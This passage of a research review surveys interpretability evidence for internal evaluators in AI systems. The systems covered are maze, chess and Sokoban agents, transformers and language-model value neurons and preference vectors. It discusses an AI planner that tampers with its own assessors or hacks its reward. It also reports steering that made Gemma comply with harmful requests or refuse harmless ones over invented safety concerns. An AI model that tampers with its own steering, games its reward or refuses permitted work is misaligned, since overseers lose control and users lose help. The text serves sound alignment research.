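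5. The planner keeps learning about the world, which includes the AI itself. It can now think about changing the assessors or the steering system, and the assessors score these thoughts like any others.

In this design, the assessors' scores drive behaviour by construction. The conflict begins at the fifth step. A person who believes that reading nihilist philosophy would make them stop caring about their children has a reason to avoid such books. Here the planner protects its present assessments from change. It can also try to change its later assessments. According to Byrnes, practically every "productivity hack" is a scheme to manipulate the signals that one's own subcortex will send later. An AI might similarly want to obey the law but wish that it didn't, and look for a way to get rid of that motive.

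Byrnes doesn't expect this kind of split by default. An AI that wants to obey the law can see that it will obey the law if it keeps this desire, so it will probably want to keep the desire. People often have desires they would rather not have, but Byrnes thinks this almost always involves pride or shame about how others see them.

This conflict differs from a daemon's takeover because the planner has no rival score of its own. It adopts a plan to change the assessors only if the current assessors rate that plan highly. The conflict is between what the assessors rate highly now and what they would rate highly after further steering.

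More accurate assessors wouldn't necessarily help. Assessors that predicted reward perfectly would give an excellent score to a plan for hacking the steering system and setting the reward to infinity, while any that predicted it imperfectly would by definition be misaligned with the reward. Byrnes proposes judging each change to the assessors by whether it brings them closer to what the designers intended, even if they then predict reward less accurately.

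In 2020, Byrnes knew of no AI that worked like this. Byrnes also warns against applying conclusions about today's language models to brain-like AI, because language models get most of their abilities from imitating text.

If someone builds a steered optimiser, its planner will grow more capable while the steering system's rules stay the same. Demski and Garrabrant warned about this imbalance. Byrnes has suggested that the steering system could be a slightly weaker AI than the planner, with several fast copies and tools for reading the planner's internal activity. But a planner with the right motivation would not try to undermine the steering system, so nobody would need to outsmart it. The steering system would have to instil this motivation before the planner can prevent further changes to its goals.

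## Testing the link in game-playing networks and small transformers

Swapping the scores of routes A and C distinguished the courier robot that searches from the one that only imitates it. Researchers can try the same test on a trained network because they can read and overwrite every number inside it. It is harder to find the right numbers and interpret the effect of changing them. Much of this work uses games, because the best move is often known and a change of plan is easy to see.

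### What each test can show

A probe can read the courier's scores even if the robot doesn't use them, and it might succeed even if the network computes no scores. If the network stores a map, a large enough probe could compute the best route itself. To rule this out, researchers train the same probe on the raw input, or on the activity of an untrained network with random parameters, and check how much worse it does.

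Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on a component. It can miss a component that matters, because a second one may do the same job and hide the loss of the first.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its activity from one run into the other. Suppose the robot has a customer in the north in one run and a customer in the south in the other. If it heads south when the experimenter copies a component's activity from the southern run into the northern one, that component carries information about the destination, and the rest of the network uses it. Patching reveals only the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs, so the result depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Steering needs no second run at the time of the test, but the experimenter has to decide how much to change the network's activity.

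Three things can make the results of these interventions misleading:

- General damage. The network may behave differently because the intervention has broken something unrelated to the score, just as removing the robot's battery would stop the deliveries.
- Correlated features. When A scores highest, the robot is usually about to take A, so a direction that seems to represent A's score may really represent the decision to take A. Steering along it would then change the route even if the score played no part.
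- Unusual activity. An intervention can push the network into a state that no real input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

The most convincing experiment is to change a score and predict which new option the network will choose. A damaged robot might well abandon route A, but damage alone gives no reason to expect it to switch to the route the new scores favour. With only a few options, it could still pick that route by luck, so the experiment also needs a comparison with random changes of the same size.

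### A maze network that tracks its cheese

Turner supervised an early experiment of this kind. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

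About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activity at the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a different maze and looked at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network's most likely move there changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% gives a rough idea of how often the replacement changes the move for reasons other than the cheese's location.

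They could also steer the network by setting a single number out of 32,768 to a high value, which often made it go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

This is good evidence that a represented location drives behaviour, but the channels don't score options. They mark a place, and the network moves towards it, much as Demski's heat-seeking missile steers towards its target. Two further results fit this reading. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the network's activity with the cheese present minus its activity without it. Subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if it could no longer see it, but adding the vector had no effect. If the vector measured how much the network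 valued cheese, adding it should have made the cheese more attractive. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also helped to predict the network's choice, even after accounting for the number of steps. It would not have helped if the network chose by comparing the lengths of the routes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so experimenters can look for information about a move on the squares that the move involves.

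Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Each has a single best line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. For patching, they paired each puzzle with a copy of the board in which a piece had been added, removed or moved. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the test would isolate whatever Leela does that the weaker network can't.

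They then copied activity from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. Copying the activity at layer 10 for the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (The log odds are the logarithm of the probability that Leela plays the move divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, which obviously matter, the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. If copying simply caused general damage, the effect would not be concentrated on the square of a move that hasn't been played yet.

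Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often connects the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Switching off this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Switching off the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

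Leela's network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network also compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles that have two roughly equally good lines. Leela gives the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once.

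The experiment shows that both lines are represented and that both affect the choice. But the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that counts against one move makes the others more likely. Two independent pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, could therefore produce the same result. Where both lines had the pattern that the layer-12 head responds to, Cruz found that the head carried information back along each line independently. Cruz also traced the influence of future moves as far as the seventh, though it was weak by then. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

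### An accurate evaluator that the chess network does not consult

Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win from the current position. This "value head" is clearly an internal evaluator. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of puzzles where the value head disagrees with the move the network plays.

Sandmann and colleagues silenced the later layers of the network to see which move it would choose if it stopped early. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the full network played a different move. They call these "forgotten puzzles". They kept only those where the network would find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. They then gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head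 rated the position after the correct move higher.

A program that tried both moves and compared their values would therefore almost always have picked the right one. The network on its own can't do this, because it chooses its move in one pass and the value head's output doesn't feed into the choice. The complete chess engine uses these values in its search, so the evaluator does help drive the engine's choice. Given enough search, the engine solves the forgotten puzzles.

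The network without search resembles the courier's imitator, since training teaches it to predict which moves the search will favour. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average. So the network did not learn these mistakes by imitating the search. Such positions most likely never came up in training.

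When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles, they found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The network had looked ahead and worked out the winning line, but later layers overrode it. The fourth step in the inference from a score to behaviour fails here, because it assumes that habits and other processes don't override what the model has picked.

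Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the override came from a learned preference for safe play, because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. They found a direction in the network's activity that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered against that direction just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. Steering against random directions had much less effect.

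Caution probably plays a part, but the steering may have done more than remove an override. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not previously solved at any layer, so there was no correct answer to uncover. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, and a bolder network would find more of them even if no correct answer had been overridden. The last layers are also very useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the final layer was rated 1,670.

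### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban gives better evidence of a network choosing between plans. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or search procedure. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that runs three times before each move.

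Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off each square. They did the same for the agent's own movements. These probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions.

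They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box by either a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Using directions from the probes, they marked the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use and added an arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the final layer, this happened in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. The 27.8% figure varied widely between sets of random directions, so a single lucky set could have looked like a real finding.

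General damage to the network can hardly explain why the agent completes the level by the route the experimenters chose. But Bush and colleagues changed the plan itself rather than a score for it, since marking a route "never" is closer to crossing it out than to lowering its rating. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists of examples, such as one where it starts to plan a direct route that turns out to be impossible and replaces it with a longer one.

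Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in an agent of the same design. They found that individual channels hold the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from there. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. To test this, they erased a channel's stored state from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image of the board. This removes the long-term plan but keeps activity closer to what occurred in training than switching the channel off would. Erasing the stored state of all the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

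The path channels also show how correlated features can weaken a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice by editing its activity. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, but editing along a probe's direction worked only 20.7% of the time. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. They found that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

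Simplified, the network plans like this:

1. Activity appears in the path channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. With each round of computation, the paths grow by about a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A path that runs into a wall picks up negative activity, which spreads back along it and erases it, so that another path can grow.
4. If two paths would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with stronger activity wins.

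Interventions support the last two steps. When the researchers made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they cut the connections through which two paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active.

In this network, a number does decide between options. Taufeeque and colleagues tested what the number measures in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route from a box to its target. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activity, each with its last two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, because that route reached the target with stronger activity. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. They had predicted that it would favour whichever path was closest to completion, and its choice changed accordingly when they changed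 the starting activity. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to swapping the courier's scores, though it involved only one level.

The number therefore doesn't measure how short a route is, although training subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step. Short paths normally finish growing first, so the agent usually takes them anyway. This looks like a mild case of what Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment.

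Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this is one. The network does generate alternatives and select among them, but its objective is crude. The activity that represents a path is also what scores it, and the competition takes place between directions at a square, not between complete solutions to the level. Some connections are stronger than others, so that "down" beats "right" when two paths are otherwise equal. Small changes to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes change the chosen plan for reasons the researchers can't explain. They call the path activity a learned value function, but add that it differs from a typical one in several important ways. If a mesa-objective has to be a separate score for whole outcomes, nobody has yet found one in this agent's planner. (The agent also has a value output, like Leela's. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably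 works by counting the active squares in the path channels, in which case it measures the plan without choosing it.)

Even a network that selects plans this way can fail in unfamiliar levels. On boards much larger than those in training, activity fades along the paths before they meet. The original agent could solve zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, it could solve levels up to 25 squares wide. This change let the agent finish the plans it needed to choose between, without changing how it chose.

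Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more copies of the agent that they trained separately. In the main copy, the mutual suppression between paths appeared within the first 1% of training. All five copies have the same design, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

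### Transformers that learn from their context

Another line of research uses "mesa-optimisation" in a sense that involves no plans or actions. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes small transformers that predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, a linear rule produces each item from the one before. The rule differs between sequences, so the transformer has to infer it from the items so far.

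The hypothesis is that the transformer does this by fitting a small model inside itself. If s₁ to s_t are the observations so far and Φ is the current guess at the rule, the inner objective is

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φ s_k‖², summed over k from 1 to t − 1

L_t(Φ) is the total squared error that Φ would have made on the sequence so far. One step of gradient descent changes Φ to Φ − η∇L_t(Φ), where η is the step size.

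Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, so the rule is to double. The objective is then ½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)². Φ starts at 0, where the slope is −10, so a step with η = 0.1 moves Φ to 1, and the predicted next number is 4. A second step moves Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. Further steps bring Φ closer to 2 and the prediction closer to 8, the correct values.

An attention layer can get the result of the first step without calculating a slope. It multiplies the current number by each earlier one, then uses these products to weight the numbers that came next:

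0.1 × (4 × 1 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* proves that a simplified attention layer with suitable parameters performs this step for sequences of vectors too. This requires each observation to be stored with the previous one, which the ordinary input doesn't do. If trained transformers use this method, their early layers should learn to make these pairs. Probes recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, confirming this prediction. On its own, this result is also compatible with other algorithms that need the same pairs.

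The researchers then designed a "mesa-layer", which finds the best Φ directly rather than in steps, with a penalty for large values of Φ. If ordinary transformers already approximate this calculation, the layer should improve them. *MesaNet* later used such a layer in language models. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026), Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues adapted MesaNet's update into a method for training the parameters of ordinary networks.

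If the hypothesis is right, the inner objective drives the transformer's output, because the error determines Φ and Φ determines the prediction. But the options the transformer compares are guesses about a rule. L_t includes only past observations, so the transformer could reduce it only by changing Φ, even if it had some way to act on the world. Garrabrant's imagined subsystem, which destroys everything surprising to make the world easier to predict, would need an objective that covers future observations and some influence over them.

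## Evaluators found in language models

Because a language model's plans can't be drawn on a game board, researchers looking for an evaluator start with something they can measure from outside, such as whether an answer is right or which of two tasks the model picks. They then search the model's internal activity for numbers that track that measurement.

### Neurons that predict a right answer

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate V(s), the chance that a model will reach the right answer if it carries on from s, the text so far. The probe is a small two-layer network that reads all the numbers in one layer of the model. (Xu and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron.) They could have trained it to predict the final result directly, but they worried that it would then rely on fixed features of the question. They used temporal-difference learning instead, which compares each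 estimate with the one before:

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) while the model is writing

δ_end = r − V(s_T) after the last token, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Training minimises the sum of the squared δs. The discount γ is so close to 1 that it has almost no effect. If the estimates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 and the answer is right, the δs are 0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.17. The loss would have been lower if the estimates had been 0.9 from the start, so the probe learns to recognise early signs of success.

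To see how many neurons the probe needed, the researchers added up the absolute weights from each neuron into the probe. They removed the neurons with the smallest totals and tested the probe again. Its accuracy hardly changed even with fewer than 1% of the neurons left. The remaining neurons are the "value neurons".

Before the model starts to write, the prediction is fairly weak. Xu and colleagues measure it by AUC, the probability that a question the model will get right receives a higher estimate than one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67 with whichever degree of pruning worked best, while question length alone gave 0.62. In the smallest model, question length predicted better than the neurons on both benchmarks. By the end of a response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

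Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B with the top 1% in a version later trained by reinforcement learning. Their reported overlap works out to roughly 44% of each set, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

### A lost score or damaged reasoning

As described earlier, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3% when the researchers switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of the reinforcement-trained model. The 20.3% is an average over four layers on the mathematics test MATH500, and the results varied widely, with 37.0% accuracy for layer 2 and 1.2% for layer 5. Switching off random neurons instead gave an average of 74.6%, and switching off neurons that a similar probe had picked for predicting the next token made no difference.

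The loss was also selective. After the intervention in layer 2, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a breakdown than the loss of a score the model used for choosing. If someone set all three of the courier robot's scores to the same value, the reweighting robot would go back to its habit and still deliver parcels. Similarly, a language model without its estimate of success would still have everything it learned from imitating text, so I would expect it to solve some problems.

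Factual recall is not a very good control for this, because the answers are short. If an intervention spoils one reasoning step in a hundred, a one-step answer is unaffected 99% of the time, but a 70-step solution is unaffected only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). That is close to the proportional loss on MATH500 from the intervention in layer 2. General damage could therefore look like damage to reasoning alone.

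Even if switching off a set of neurons impaired only certain tasks, those neurons wouldn't have to be involved in reward. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes six models in which small sets of neurons, which nobody had selected for predicting success, matter for particular kinds of task. Switching off the neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0%. Switching off the neurons for language lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on everything else by less than 0.5%.

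Xu and colleagues name two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick different neurons, and the chosen neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activity. They partly checked the second. Switching off the neurons with the most extreme activity in layer 2 did not hurt performance, but switching off rogue dimensions, which dominate comparisons between activity patterns, lowered it by 9.4 points. A stricter control would remove random activity of the same total size. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo applied that control to features that distinguish a mathematics-trained model from its base model. The features passed a reproducibility test across training runs, but removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than the matched random removal.

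(Xu and colleagues also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, without describing its results.)

The missing experiment is to raise and lower the value neurons' estimate and test predictions of what the model will do. Xu and colleagues propose this as a next step. Jiang and colleagues' steering made Qwen3-8B persist or backtrack, which is better evidence that an estimate of success drives some of a model's behaviour.

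### Dopamine neurons, and a search added from outside

In animals, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues looked for neurons that do something similar while a model reasons. They split each response into paragraphs, had the model finish the problem many times from the end of each one, and took the share of correct answers as V. δ is the change in V from one paragraph to the next. They trained a second probe to predict δ, and the same pruning left a small set of "dopamine neurons".

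One of these, in layer 5, peaks in the published examples when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relation is weaker than in these examples. Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs where V changed by more than 0.3, and even then the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes averaged 0.281 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

They then used the probe to guide a search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate paragraphs and the search kept the one with the highest predicted δ. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. A probe trained on MATH500 also improved accuracy on the school mathematics problems, to 94.4% from 90.7% for random picks.

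All four candidates start from the same text, so V(s_{t−1}) is the same for each, and ranking them by δ is the same as ranking them by V(s_t). This is a one-step search by value, the comparison that Leela's network could have used to solve its forgotten puzzles. Here too, the researchers made the comparison. The improvement shows that the model's activity contains information about which paragraph is better, and that ordinary sampling does not use all of it. If the model already chose its paragraphs by this score, choosing by it again should add little.

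The probe also reads each paragraph after the model has written it, when it is too late to use the score to choose among alternatives. The model could still respond to a drop in the score by going back, which fits Jiang and colleagues' results better than choosing among alternatives does.

### Temporal-difference signals in a game played in text

A prediction error can also help a model learn while it reads. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a small game described in its prompt. The model first went left or right, which brought no reward and led to one of two places. There it went left or right again and received a reward. To play well, it had to credit the first move for the reward that followed the second.

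Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does this by keeping a value Q for every action in every situation. After each move it computes

δ = reward + γ · (best Q in the next situation) − Q of the action taken

and shifts Q part of the way towards the new estimate. If going left has a Q of 2 but turns out to lead to a place worth 6, δ is 4 (with γ = 1), although the move itself earned nothing.

Over 100 games of 30 rounds, Llama did clearly better than chance, and Q-learning described its choices better than a version that counted only immediate rewards. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity. These are separate networks that rewrite activity as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. In block 34, they found a feature whose activity correlated with δ at 0.58. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning.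 Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama's choices look less like Q-learning. When they forced the δ feature to a strongly negative value, later activity tracked the Q-values less well.

This is closer to a score used to choose actions, because Q-values differ between the available actions. Still, Demircan and colleagues disrupted the values but did not set them to new ones and predict which action Llama would take. Their control is also rather easy to pass, since a feature that is rarely active would have a low correlation and removing it would have little effect.

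It is also not obvious whose values these are. In the first game, the prompt told Llama to maximise reward. In a second task, Llama only predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning program in a five-by-five grid, and some of its features tracked that program's values and errors. Switching off four of these features made its predictions worse. Similar error signals appeared in a third task, where Llama predicted a random walk through a network of places and there was no reward. A model that has learned to follow temporal-difference learning wherever it occurs in text can use it to play a game without having any lasting interest in the reward.

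### A vector fitted to the model's own choices

Gilg and colleagues looked for something closer to liking. They had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from mathematics to requests for harmful material, and gave a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the same kind of choice. For each model, they calculated a utility for every task, choosing the numbers that best explained the model's choices. They then showed the model each task alone and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the model's activity at the marker that closes the user's turn. The probe's weights are the "preference vector".

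They set three criteria for calling this an evaluative representation:

- It predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
- Its reading of a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on that topic, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse in every case, so the preference vector encodes more than which topics the model prefers.

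For the second criterion, they kept the tasks fixed and changed the context. After a prompt such as "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In a subtler test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated an activity. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma, the matching task's score responded the most out of 50 tasks.

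The reversal between harmful and harmless tasks when Gemma plays an evil character is less general. It appeared when the researchers read the probe at the end of a response that carried out the task. When they read it at the end of the user's request, the gap between the two kinds of task narrowed but did not reverse, and the same was true in Qwen at both places.

Gemma easily meets the third criterion. The steering described earlier, which moved the steered task's share of choices from about 0.01 to 0.99, used 150 pairs of tasks in both orders and acted at layer 23. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was not. Steering only one of the two tasks gave about half the effect, and when both were harmless it mostly made the steered task less popular. (Gilg and colleagues settled on the maximum strength after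 seeing the results, partly to keep the output coherent.)

Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicts better there than in Gemma. It shifted the share of choices by 0.06 at the best layer, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single direction. Still, the preference that the probe reads very accurately from Qwen has not been shown to drive its choices.

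### The layer that predicts and the layer that steers

In Gemma, the vector transfers best to new cases at layer 32 but steers best at layer 23. Steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26 and fails above layer 35.

Another experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, then copied the activity at the closing marker from one run into the other. Between layers 28 and 34, copying a single layer reversed the model's choice more than half the time. At layer 35 the effect almost vanished. Their tentative account of the process goes like this:

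1. In the middle layers, the model evaluates each task at the words that describe it. Steering works here.
2. It then stores its choice at the closing marker.
3. Later layers read the choice from there, and have finished doing so by layer 35.

The preference can still be read from the marker well beyond layer 35, but changing the activity there no longer changes the choice. If Gilg and colleagues had intervened only in late layers, they would have found an accurate score that had no effect on the choice.

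The marker seems to hold a position, such as "the second one", as well as a preference between two tasks. When the researchers copied activity from all layers into a prompt with two new tasks, the choice still reversed 31% of the time, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same. The preference probe can't have learned the position, because it was trained on prompts with a single task.

### Gemma's choices without the vector

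Besides steering, which adds to the score, Gilg and colleagues tested removing the vector from Gemma's activity at every token. 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–97% the same.

Steering with the vector therefore changes Gemma's choices, even though removing it has little effect. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions, so the others suffice when one is removed. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, though the random removals make this harder to believe. When they repeatedly removed the best direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes predicted almost as well on familiar kinds of task, but only the first direction generalised to new topics.

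The vector still counts as driving Gemma's choices, because driving is defined by what happens under an intervention. But the removal experiment suggests that the vector contributes very little to those choices in normal use, so a developer who deleted it to remove a bad preference would probably find that the preference remained.

The vector does more than rank tasks. Applying it throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Strong negative steering made the model refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, and strong positive steering sometimes made it reject work as beneath it. In long documents, the effect depended on where the vector was applied. Gemma raised an ethical problem with a harmless business request 49% of the time when the researchers steered negatively on the relevant passage, but 2% of the time when they did so on a neutral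 passage. The vector seems to function as a judgement about the text it is applied to.

### How far the vector carries over to other personas

A chatbot's preferences depend on the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil character, and measured each one's utilities. For all six, the vector predicted the persona's choices better than the usual assistant's utilities did, which suggests that the vector doesn't represent only what the assistant likes.

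The evil character, whose utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146, is the hardest case. Applying the assistant's vector to the model's activity while it plays this character gives predictions that correlate with the character's utilities at +0.243, though this accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Probes trained on any one persona also carried over to every other persona, but remained biased towards the preferences of the persona they were trained on.

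Steering carried over much more completely. On average over the six personas, the steered task's share of choices went from about 0.05 to 0.95. Steering also made the evil character choose helpful tasks when the researchers applied it to those tasks. If the vector had been measuring obedience to the persona prompt, steering should have pushed the character towards harm whichever task it was applied to. In open conversation, an automated judge rated the evil character as more evil under positive steering, but the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

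The evidence is mixed when the character comes from training rather than a prompt. A probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's utilities (−0.10), and the sadist's probe failed to predict the assistant's (+0.05). They note that both of their failures come from the larger model. Smaller models may represent different characters' preferences along shared directions because they have less capacity.

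### Goodness, truth and emotion

A direction that makes a model choose a task might represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues' vector also separates true statements from false ones in both models. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had found a single axis that controls a model's choices between good and bad and lines up almost perfectly with its judgements of true and false. They call it the "valence-assent axis". Perhaps Gemma picks a steered task because the vector attaches a general "yes" to the task's text. The vector would still act as a score that drives choice, but "liking" would be a misleading name for it.

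A model's representation of one kind of value can also interfere with its judgements of another. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes directions for moral, grammatical and economic value. Removing a value direction changed a model's ratings of value but not its ratings of unrelated attributes. Removing the moral direction from Qwen 2.5 7B also raised the correlation between its judgements of economic value and the correct values from 0.20 to 0.55. The models were asked for these ratings, so the results don't show how the directions affect a model's actions.

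Emotion concepts also influence what models write. Gilg and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity on stories about different emotions. Sofroniew's team identified 171 directions for emotion concepts this way and showed that they causally shape what the model generates. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering shifted all nine models tested in the expected direction. The size of the shift varied several hundredfold between models, mostly because the overall geometry of their activity differed, so it can't be used to compare how strongly the models represent emotions.

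Steering also damaged the text in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026). Three raters who did not know how each text had been steered agreed that steering along a line between joy and anger changed the emotional tone as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the more basic objection that steering can't show that an emotion is the model's own. A model trained on human writing needs concepts of fear and joy to predict what people will say, and these concepts influence its output because it uses them to make predictions. To attribute an emotion to the model itself, the paper requires a structure that tracks how things are going for the system and that human emotion concepts in the training text don't fully explain.

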